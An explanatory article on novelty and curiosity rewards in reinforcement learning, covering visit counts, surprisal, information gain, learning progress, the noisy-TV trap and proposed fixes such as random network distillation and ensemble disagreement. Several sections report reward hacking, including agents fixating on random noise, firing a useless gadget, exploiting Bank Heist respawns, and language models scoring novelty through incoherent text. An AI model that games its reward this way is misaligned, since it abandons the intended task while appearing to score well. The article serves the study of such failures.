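# How novelty and curiosity rewards go wrong, and what it would take to bound them

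## What are novelty rewards, and why are agents given them?

A novelty reward is a numerical reward that a learning system gives itself for encountering or producing something unlike what came before. Engineers add such rewards to agents that must explore unfamiliar environments, and to text and image generators that would otherwise repeat themselves. Related terms include curiosity reward and exploration bonus. The broadest term is intrinsic reward, which covers any reward the system generates internally, as opposed to the extrinsic reward for the task itself, such as a game score or a correct answer. Novelty rewards have helped agents solve problems that defeated earlier methods, but systems can also easily collect them from random noise, pointless distractions, dangerous situations or gibberish without achieving what the rewards were meant to encourage, which is known as reward hacking.

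### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to make the total reward over time as large as possible, usually with later rewards given slightly less weight. The agent starts without knowing how the environment works, so it faces a trade-off between exploitation, which repeats behaviour already known to succeed, and exploration, which tries unfamiliar behaviour that may turn out better (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *VIME*).

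The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. This is enough where rewards are frequent, but it tends to fail where they are sparse, because the agent gets no signal for improving its policy until it reaches the goal. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) call the hope of reaching the goal by chance futile in all but the simplest environments. The standard example of this problem is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero on it.

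*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that must learn to move a ball it cannot reach. The robot can do this only by pushing a joystick that moves a toy crane, which then pushes the ball. If the engineer rewards only ball movement, nearly every random sequence of motor commands earns zero, and most do not even touch the joystick. Adding rewards for apparent progress can mislead the learner. Oudeyer gives the example of a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a cupboard. A reward for bringing the hand closer to the box would teach the baby to stretch at the foot of the cupboard, when the solution is to walk away and fetch a chair. Rewards like this, which increase with small steps that lead away from the solution, are called deceptive.

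The usual remedy is to leave the task reward alone and add a second one. In the notation of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), slightly simplified, the agent trains on the sum

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

where the coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two. With β at zero this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the extrinsic term it is pure exploration. The sum is a different objective from the task, so a bonus that never fades can go on pulling the policy away from what the designer wanted. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly allows the coefficient to shrink as training proceeds, and asks that the bonus itself fall to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

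### Four ways to compute the reward

The simplest intrinsic reward is based on visit counts. If the agent has been in a state n times, the bonus is 1/√n (some researchers use 1/n). A cleaning robot whose floor plan is divided into squares would earn 1 for its first visit to a square, a half for the fourth and a tenth for the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that the margin of error around an estimate shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples, so the bonus tracks how uncertain the agent still is.

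Counting breaks down in large worlds, where almost no state occurs twice. Houthooft and colleagues worked out that for one simulated walking robot, even a coarse grid with ten bins per dimension would need a table of 10²⁶ entries. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a model that assigns a probability to every possible observation. Let ρ be the probability of an observation before the agent sees it and ρ′ the probability the same model assigns after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count is then

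N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an observation once more hardly changes its probability, the observation was already familiar and the pseudo-count N is large. If the probability jumps, N is close to zero. In a test on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time.

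A second kind of reward measures prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what each action will lead to, and earns more the worse the prediction turns out. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

r_intrinsic = −log p(features of the next observation | current observation, action)

This quantity is called surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome to which the model gave probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. An agent that has learned that doors open when pushed gets almost no reward for pushing open another door, but a large reward the first time a door turns out to be locked.

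The formula uses features because predicting raw pixels is hard and mostly pointless. In an example from Pathak and colleagues, leaves move in a breeze, and no model will predict their exact positions, which make no difference to the agent. Pathak and colleagues instead trained a network to guess which action the agent had taken between two successive observations (inverse dynamics). The network can do this without encoding anything irrelevant to the agent's own actions. The curiosity reward is the prediction error measured in that network's features.

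Information gain measures a change of belief. Here the agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis θ about how its world works, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. The reward is the distance between the new beliefs and the old:

r_intrinsic = D_KL[ p(θ | history, new observation) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same. A detective's beliefs change a lot when she finds a fingerprint that only one suspect could have left, but they don't change if any of the suspects could have left it.

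Learning progress is the fall in prediction error. If e_n is the model's error on some event and e_(n+1) is its error on the same event after one more piece of information, the reward is e_n − e_(n+1). *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the example of someone learning to juggle three balls, first for one second, then two, then four, and grinning at each improvement. An agent that stays in the dark soon stops earning reward because it already predicts everything perfectly, and an agent watching white noise earns none because its predictions never improve. Oudeyer's robot learned the joystick, the crane and the ball in a few hours when it set its own goals and practised those on which it was improving fastest.

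Schmidhuber, who built several of the early systems, dates the reward for prediction error to 1990, the reward for improvement to 1991 and the reward for change of belief to 1995. To see how these rewards differ, suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and considers the two equally likely. The probability of tails is then one quarter.

| Reward | First tails | Hundredth tails |
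|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√n | 1 | 0.1 |
| Surprisal | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 |
| Learning progress (in log probability) | 1 bit | 0 |

The first tails proves the coin is fair, so there is nothing left to learn. Information gain and learning progress immediately drop to zero, while the count bonus declines slowly and surprisal stays at one bit per toss forever.

### Novelty, surprise and two kinds of uncertainty

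Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that novelty and surprise are different, though engineers often use the words interchangeably. An observation is novel if nothing close to it is in memory, and surprising if it contradicts a prediction. Finding your car locked when you thought you had just pressed the unlock button is surprising but not novel, because a locked car is familiar. Novelty without surprise is harder to find, since an agent that is always making predictions will rarely have predicted something it has never met. Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise accompanies novelty often and perhaps always.

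*Novelty is not surprise*, which models human decision-making, defines surprise as a property of a transition, given the current state and the chosen action, and novelty as a property of a state, based on how rarely that state has occurred. In the formulas above, visit counts therefore measure novelty and surprisal measures surprise. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, add that a stimulus is less novel the more often and the more recently similar stimuli have occurred, and the more closely it resembles them.

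The coin points to a second distinction. Before the first toss, part of the agent's uncertainty came from not knowing which coin it had. That part is reducible (the technical word is epistemic), because more data removes it. The rest came from the chanciness of a fair toss and is irreducible (aleatoric). Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved that for an agent with ideal Bayesian predictions the two add up exactly:

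expected surprisal = expected information gain + irreducible entropy

Entropy here means the average surprisal that remains once the agent knows how the world works. For the first toss, the sum is 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50 bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, the sum is 1 = 0 + 1 bits. The prediction error that remains after the agent has learned everything it can is called the noise floor. An agent rewarded for surprisal keeps receiving reward at that level, so an endless source of unpredictable observations (a "noisy TV") can hold a curious agent's attention indefinitely.

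Randomness is only one of the things that keep prediction error high. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a paper that proposes a bonus based on imitating a fixed random network, list four sources:

1. Too little data: the model has seen few examples like this one.
2. Randomness: the outcome is a matter of chance.
3. A wrong model: the model lacks information it would need, or is too limited to represent the pattern.
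4. Failed optimisation: a good predictor exists within the model's range, but training does not find it.

The designer wants to reward only the error that comes from a shortage of data, because it marks a place where a visit will teach the agent something. Error from a wrong model or a failed optimisation is hard to classify as reducible or irreducible, because better engineering would remove it but more visits might not. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A short program can generate all of them, but a simple statistical learner that looks at the last few digits will never predict the next one better than chance, as if the digits were random. In practice the measured error combines all four sources, and its size doesn't show how much each contributed.

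Even a perfectly computed reward is a proxy for what the designer wants, which is evidence about how the environment works. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines these proxies using an imaginary machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display switched off. The display shows random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing. The paper proves that, with its count bonus and any horizon of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection. So does every policy that maximises discounted surprisal. Information gain favours inspection over every finite horizon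 and under every discount. All policies tie only in the limit of unlimited time without discounting, because patient watching drives the average uncertainty to zero in either mode. These results are about perfect optimisers, so stronger training would not correct the preference for the display.

### Why the method was attractive

The weakness of prediction error was known by 1991, when Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress instead. But prediction error takes little compute to calculate, and as late as 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Prediction-error rewards became popular because they worked, at least in games and simulated robots.

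Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to a standard agent, and within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge it was consistently passing through 15 of the 24 rooms. Houthooft and colleagues rewarded agents for approximate information gain in simulated control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright to earn a single point. Agents that explored these tasks by adding noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with only a curiosity reward, and it got through a large part of the first level.

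The broadest test was the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, who rewarded agents for prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a reward of one point for every moment alive is enough for a high score. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with features from an untrained random network did so in 70%.

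The mechanism is easiest to see in Breakout. As the ball removes bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent scores points as a by-product of seeking novelty. Losing all its lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learns to stay alive. In Mario, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the curious agent discovered 11 levels. In Pong, with curiosity driving both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

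Curiosity also helped agents earn task rewards. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents trained on the sum of task reward and curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. In preliminary runs on five Atari games with sparse rewards, adding curiosity improved scores in four, using untuned weights of 1.0 for the task reward and 0.01 for curiosity.

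Beating a random player in 75% of the games does not mean that the curious agents played well, though in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In other games they did worse than random agents. The paper cites Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where exploration went badly or had little to do with the score. It attributes the successes to game designers, who lay out their games so that new sights and points tend to come together. In an environment that nobody designed for a curious player, seeking novelty may not help an agent do the task.

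### Relatives in generators and in evolution

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, often with a single reward at the end for a correct answer, so the signal is again sparse. For models that act over many steps, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) supplements this reward with a penalty for observations that add nothing to what the agent already knows. For generators, the usual counterpart is a diversity bonus, a training reward that grows as outputs differ more from one another. This bonus often compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt, whereas an exploring agent's novelty reward compares what it encounters with its own past.

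*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) scores the novelty of each response in a batch using the model's internal representations. It computes how strongly each response would influence a linear model fitted to the whole batch. A response in a direction that the others already cover scores low, and an isolated one scores high. This bonus is added to the total reward with a weight of 0.1. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode roughly what a sentence means. Researchers have not agreed on a measure, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise some novelty scores just by writing incoherently.

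Evolutionary computation independently developed a similar idea. Its programs breed a population of candidate solutions and ordinarily keep those with the highest fitness, meaning performance on the task. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2008, instead selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Novelty is often measured as the distance between a candidate's behaviour and the most similar past behaviour. Some versions combine novelty with the task reward and others ignore the task, according to Oudeyer, and searching for novelty has sometimes proved essential to solving difficult problems, where selecting for fitness leads to dead ends.

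## How does random noise trap a curious agent?

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets less and less reward from anything it can learn, because its predictions improve with every visit. But it gets the same reward every time from a source of pure chance. Eventually the random source becomes the most rewarding thing it knows, and the agent stops exploring. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows endless static.

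### Two corridors

An agent explores a hypothetical building with two corridors. Corridor A has a fixed pattern painted on its wall, and the agent's squared error in predicting that pattern halves with each visit. Corridor B has a lamp that is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, independently on each visit. The best prediction for the lamp is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 either way, so the squared error is always 0.25. Any other prediction g has a higher expected squared error, 0.25 + (g − 0.5)².

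| Visit | Reward in corridor A | Reward in corridor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

The corridors give equal rewards on the third visit. From the fourth visit B gives more, so an agent that maximises its reward stays there. The total reward from A's pattern can never exceed 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), however often the agent returns. The lamp's total reaches 2 after eight visits and keeps growing with each further visit.

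Giving the agent more to learn would delay this outcome but not prevent it. Suppose the agent is beside the lamp and knows of a distant unexplored corridor just like A. Its first two visits there would earn 1.5, compared with 0.5 from the lamp over the same two steps, so the trip gains 1. But each step spent walking gives up the 0.25 it would have earned at the lamp. If the walk there and back takes more than four steps, even an agent that plans perfectly would stay at the lamp. The agent also learns each pattern only partly, because it abandons the pattern once its error drops below 0.25.

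When an agent is rewarded for surprisal, the reward fades as the agent learns to predict its environment, except for the part that comes from the entropy of the transitions. The agent therefore seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy, as Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study. Given a choice between tossing a coin (1 bit of entropy per toss) and rolling a die (about 2.6 bits per roll), it will roll the die forever.

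Giving curiosity a small weight does not necessarily help. Suppose the weight is 0.01, the task gives a reward of 1 at a goal 350 steps away, and the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step. From the starting point, the goal is worth 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 0.03. A lamp within reach yields 0.01 × 0.25 on every step, which adds up to 0.25 after discounting. The lamp is therefore worth about eight times as much as the goal, even to an agent that knows the way to the goal. Shrinking the weight during training reduces the lamp's reward and the reward for real discoveries by the same proportion.

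On a screen, the errors for individual pixels add up. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reproduced the trap on a 30 by 30 grid of squares, each showing the agent an image of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each square always shows the same image. In the right half, every visit produces a new random one. The best prediction for a random pixel is again 0.5, so the distance between the predicted and actual images is always √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. This distance is the noise floor for the right half, while the noise floor for the left half is zero.

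The agent started at the boundary, on the random side. When its reward was raw prediction error, it spent 11.2% of its time in the learnable half early in training, and almost none by step 15,000 of 35,000. Its final error on the learnable squares averaged 7.11, no better than an untrained model's. An agent that wandered at random, with no reward at all, learned more and finished with an error of 2.35. Random wandering works well on this grid because there are no walls, so the agent easily drifts into the learnable half. It would do much worse in a maze.

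### The television in the maze

In the usual form of the thought experiment, the agent has a remote control. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a television with a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and a remote that switches to a random channel at every press. The shows soon stop being novel, but the agent still can't predict which one will come next. With ten equally likely channels, every press produces 3.3 bits of surprisal, whether it is the first or the thousandth.

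An agent rewarded by visit counts would earn less and less from those ten shows. But static would also trap this agent. Two hundred random pixels can form about 10⁶⁰ different images, so the same image practically never appears twice, and the agent earns the first-visit bonus for each one. Pathak and colleagues warned in 2017 that exploration by counting states shares this weakness.

Burda and colleagues had not observed the trap in any of their experiments on games, so in 2018 they designed an environment to demonstrate it. They took the nine-room maze that curious agents had already learned to solve, added a television, and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both for agents with inverse-dynamics features and for agents with features from an untrained random network.

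Some of the agents eventually reached the goal consistently when training ran long enough, so the experiment is better evidence of a long delay than of a permanent trap. These agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the screen once they had found the goal, which an agent driven by curiosity alone would lack.

### Traps that nobody built

Two months later, the trap appeared in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Agents given a bonus based on errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Burda and colleagues reported this in their paper on random network distillation, which compared that older kind of bonus with their new one.

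The cause was a setting called sticky actions, which makes the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action. Researchers use it to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent near the edge of a room may take an extra step, so it cannot predict whether the next screen will show the same room or the neighbouring one.

The randomness in this case is slight, a single extra step, but the prediction error is large because the whole screen changes. Suppose the agent crosses with probability p, and the two possible screens are a distance d apart. The best prediction lies between them, and its expected squared error is

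p(1 − p) · d²

For the lamp, p is ½ and d is 1, which gives 0.25 again. An equally random event earns more reward if its possible outcomes look more different from each other, and few things in the game change the view as much as walking into another room.

The agents finished with an average score of 400, compared with 2,497 for agents without a curiosity bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye, where agents scored 33 with the bonus and 105 without it, and in Pitfall!, where both kinds of agent scored zero. In the other three games they tested, the bonus made little difference to scores in Gravitar and Solaris, and raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,712.

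A high score can also hide the trap. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, noticed this in gameplay videos from earlier research on inverse-dynamics curiosity. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a car through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in new places. The curious agent drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would be or when the dynamite would explode.

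This behaviour happened to earn a lot of points, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the car's coverage of the maze fell sharply just as its score began to rise. An agent with a reward designed to ignore noise covered more of the maze but scored worse. The large-scale study had judged its agents mainly by their game scores, so it could easily have missed such traps.

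It is still unclear how often the trap arises when experimenters don't create it. Most later experiments add the noise deliberately, often through an extra action that replaces the game screen with a random photograph. Robots would probably run into the trap more often than game-playing agents do. Pathak and colleagues mention shadows, other moving agents and imprecision in a robot's own movements as sources of unpredictable observations. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration despite such noise as an open problem.

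### Why a remote control defeats inverse-dynamics features

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes noise already present in the environment, such as a television left on, from noise the agent triggers, such as a television it can switch on. The difference is crucial for inverse-dynamics features, which Pathak and colleagues introduced partly as a defence against noise.

Pathak and colleagues train one network to guess the agent's last action. A second network predicts the first one's features, and its error is the curiosity reward. They wanted the features to represent only things the agent controls and things that affect it but are outside its control, such as a car with another driver. Static on a distant wall gives no clue to whether the agent turned left or right, so representing it wouldn't help the first network guess the action.

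This worked when they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a 3D maze where the best route to the goal took 270 steps. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels did much worse, though it had solved the same task without the noise.

A later test was less favourable to inverse-dynamics curiosity. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find goals in randomly generated mazes, then filled the lower right quarter of the view with noise. The average score of agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity fell from 23.8 to 7.7. But the score of agents with no curiosity reward also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6. Much of the damage must therefore have come from an effect of the noise unrelated to curiosity, perhaps the difficulty of learning to navigate from a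 partly random image.

The defence fails when the agent can trigger the noise. Suppose the agent presses a button that switches the television to a random channel, and the picture changes from channel 3 to channel 7. The change is now the best evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training pushes the first network to represent it. This network computes features for each observation separately, so it can detect the change only if its features for the two channels differ. The second network must then predict the features of the next observation. Its input includes the button press but nothing that indicates which channel will come up, so its error never goes away.

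Such a television does not fit well into the scheme of Pathak and colleagues. It is relevant because the agent controls when the picture changes, but the agent does not control what appears next.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* measured the effect in MountainCar, a simple driving simulation, by dividing the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many an agent visited during training. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent visited 90.9% of them. Coverage fell to 12.8% with an added control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. Some loss was inevitable because a frozen car cannot explore, but inverse-dynamics curiosity lost 86% of its coverage, while the six other methods tested with the same control lost between 12% and 64%.

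Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when they added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting pixels were just as vulnerable. In a simpler world of rooms and doors, an action that otherwise did nothing filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. An agent rewarded for pixel-prediction errors then visited far fewer places than without the noise.

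Inverse-dynamics features may also leave out important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues point out. For example, Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include the car with another driver, but that car's position may not help the network predict which way the agent just turned. If it doesn't, training won't teach the network to represent the car.

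### Predictable events that look random

A predictable event can also trap an agent if the agent's model cannot learn the pattern. Suppose the lamp in corridor B alternates between on and off with each visit. A model with a memory of the previous visit will soon predict the lamp perfectly, and the reward will disappear. But if the model's only input is the present moment, it cannot do better than predicting 0.5, so its error will stay at 0.25, as it would if the lamp were random. Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm can have the same effect.

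Savinov and colleagues found an example by accident. They used a maze simulator whose standard actions include firing a gadget that tags walls, which doesn't help with navigation. Agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition. The result of a shot should in theory be predictable, but according to Savinov and Lillicrap, predicting it apparently requires more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has.

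The researchers also ran the maze without any task reward and measured how much ground the agents covered. Curious agents scored 72, while agents with no reward at all scored 191. The curious agents' coverage rose early in training and then declined. This fits the pattern of the two corridors, in which the agent explores while there are easy things to learn, then settles on whatever still surprises it.

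Removing the firing action hardly helped. The curious agents' coverage was 87, compared with 217 for the others. The curious agents tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect that a single movement changes the view most there, which makes the next image hardest to predict.

In these mazes, the curiosity reward helped slightly when the agents also received a task reward and the goal was hard to reach. Curious agents had an average score of 11.2 in one maze type, against 8.6 for agents trained on the task reward alone, and 2.7 against 1.5 in another. They did slightly worse in the easier version, where an agent sometimes starts in the same room as the goal.

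More memory or a better model could eventually remove the reward for the alternating lamp, and perhaps for the shots at the wall, but neither would change the reward for a random lamp. If an agent's error has stayed at 0.25 for a thousand visits, the agent cannot tell from the error alone whether the lamp is alternating or random.

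## Can a reward for curiosity ignore noise?

An agent can leave a random lamp once it notices that its predictions have stopped improving, even if it never learns that the lamp is random. Rewarding the agent for improvement is the oldest fix for the noisy-TV problem, and researchers have since proposed several others. Most of these try to reward only the prediction error that further visits would remove. They estimate that error in different ways, so they differ in which kinds of noise they still reward by mistake.

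### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress, Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, pays the agent for the fall in its error. A close relative is noise-floor subtraction:

r = current error − noise floor

In the two corridors, the noise floor is 0 for the painted pattern and 0.25 for the lamp. Once the model predicts 0.5 for the lamp, the average rewards are as follows.

| Visit | Pattern: learning progress | Pattern: error above floor | Lamp: either reward |
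|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The pattern's rewards still fade as the agent learns, but the lamp no longer gives any reward. An agent standing beside the lamp now gets more reward by walking to an unexplored corridor, however far away it is.

The table uses average errors, which the agent can't observe. It sees one outcome at a time, and the easiest way to measure progress is to compare the errors before and after training on that same outcome. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the lamp is on, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The squared error on this outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0475. It would have received the same reward if the lamp had been off. Yet the prediction has become slightly worse, because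 its expected error on the next visit has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525. If training continues in steps of this size, the lamp gives a reward of about 0.05 per visit forever, which is more than the pattern gives from the fifth visit on.

Learning progress can also be zero where there is a lot to learn. If an agent needs ten visits before its error on a pattern begins to fall, those visits earn no reward, as with the lamp. The same happens with a lamp that alternates between on and off if the model has no memory. The agent avoids getting stuck on noise, but also abandons a pattern that a better model could have learned.

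In 2018, Burda and colleagues decided against rewarding improvement in prediction because the existing methods required a lot of computation and were hard to scale. They changed the prediction problem instead.

### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation uses two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The second, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list. Its error is the reward:

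r = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The correct answer depends only on the agent's current observation, so it isn't random. The engineer can also give both networks the same architecture, which guarantees that a perfect predictor exists. Burda and colleagues argued that these properties remove randomness and a wrong model, two of the four sources of prediction error they had listed.

It does deal with the two-room trap in Montezuma's Revenge, because both screens soon become familiar and the reward for seeing either fades. The reward for watching a television with ten channels would fade for the same reason. Agents with no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms, and the best agent trained on both task and curiosity rewards often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

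Static is different because every frame is new. The predictor can learn the target's average output for static, but the output varies slightly from frame to frame. To get unseen frames right, the predictor would have to match the target on images in general. It would then also match the target on the first view of an undiscovered room, and the agent would earn nothing for finding the room.

To check whether the predictor might generalise too well, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of the handwritten digit 0 mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The error on new images of the other digit stayed high when the predictor had seen few examples of it, and fell as the number grew. This reassured them that the method detects novelty. But the bonus works only because the predictor fails on unfamiliar images, and a screen of static produces unfamiliar images endlessly.

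Later tests confirmed the weakness. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found that distillation explored a world of rooms and doors well, but did poorly once the agent could trigger noise. It also failed in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the agent could call up random photographs.

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) tested different kinds of noise in one maze. Agents with distillation explored the whole maze when obstacles moved at random, because the obstacles could take only a limited number of positions. The agents did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of all frames. They did much worse when the pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing, because it could then fill its view with noise at will.

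### Asking several models

Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the expected squared error of a prediction consists of noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on different examples, and variance is how much those predictions differ from one another. A curious agent should look for high variance, since this is the part that more data will reduce.

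Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, estimated the variance by training five models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction:

r = average over models of ‖prediction of model i − mean prediction‖²

Suppose five models of the lamp start with predictions of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The reward is the variance of these predictions, which is 0.02. As the agent gathers data, all five predictions approach 0.5. If each model predicts the average of its own sample, the variance after n visits is roughly 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after a hundred visits. Each prediction still differs from the lamp's actual state by about 0.5, but the reward shrinks toward zero because the predictions are nearly the same.

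Pathak and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after training had converged, but disagreement fell to almost zero for both. Agents rewarded for disagreement also did better than agents rewarded for prediction error in the maze with the remote-controlled television and in Atari games with sticky actions.

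These results gave the method a good reputation. The benchmark *URLB* (2021) describes disagreement as not susceptible to the noisy TV, and distillation as possibly susceptible. A year later, Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement resisted their noise in the world of rooms and doors but not in Super Mario Bros. or Space Invaders. In Mario, uniformly random pixels hurt it considerably more than random photographs did.

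They suggest that the estimate fails when the trap contains many new states, probably because the models take the current frame as input. After a frame of static, all five must predict what follows an image that none of them was trained on, so nothing in their training makes their predictions agree.

The opposite failure can occur when models that train on similar data converge on the same answer too early, which ends the reward before the agent has learned much. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) measured disagreement of only about 10⁻⁷ among networks that estimated future reward, and replaced disagreement with a bonus based on visit counts. Training several models also takes more compute than training one.

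### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

A single network can predict both the next observation and how far off that prediction is likely to be. In the agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues built, the network has two outputs: a mean μ for each part of the next observation s, and a variance v. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

r = ‖s − μ‖² − η · (sum of the predicted variances)

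The network learns the variance by minimising the following quantity for each part of the observation:

(squared error) / v + λ · log v

Predicting a large variance makes the first term small, but the logarithm keeps the network from predicting a large variance for everything. If the average squared error is E, the best choice is v = E/λ. With λ = 1, the network learns a variance of 0.25 for the lamp, and with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

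The method can fail to reward novelty, because E is the whole error, including whatever the model has not learned yet. If the variance output matches the error on the painted pattern, the pattern's reward is zero too. The agent gets a reward for novelty only while the variance output underestimates the error in unfamiliar places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise from novelty, and that variance estimates are least reliable in new territory, where a curious agent most needs them.

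In practice, the results depended on the settings. In the world of rooms and doors, with η = 1, agents with λ = 0.1 visited 100 places without the noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, the value that should subtract the right amount, they visited 85 places without the noise and only 5 with it. By the formula above, λ = 0.1 should make the network overstate the variance tenfold. The researchers chose it because the mostly empty observations biased the network against predicting any uncertainty. They also kept the reward from going below zero. Their results in Mario depended less on the settings.

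With well-chosen settings, their method was the only one they tested that did not fail badly in Mario with random pixels. In Bank Heist, one version of the agent found an unexpected strategy of robbing no banks, so the police never chased it and it could drive around undisturbed. In five runs, the agent explored well in two, explored extremely well in two, and stopped exploring in one.

Furutanpey and Dustdar go further and penalise noise. Their target is

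r = information gain − w · irreducible entropy

where w sets the size of the penalty. An agent that knows a coin is fair loses w for every toss. This gives it a reason to move away from noise, but noise may also lie on the way to something worth learning. The deployed reward therefore waives the penalty when the next few steps promise enough novelty. So far the researchers have tried it on only two 10 by 10 grids, one with randomly moving butterflies and one with a fixed maze.

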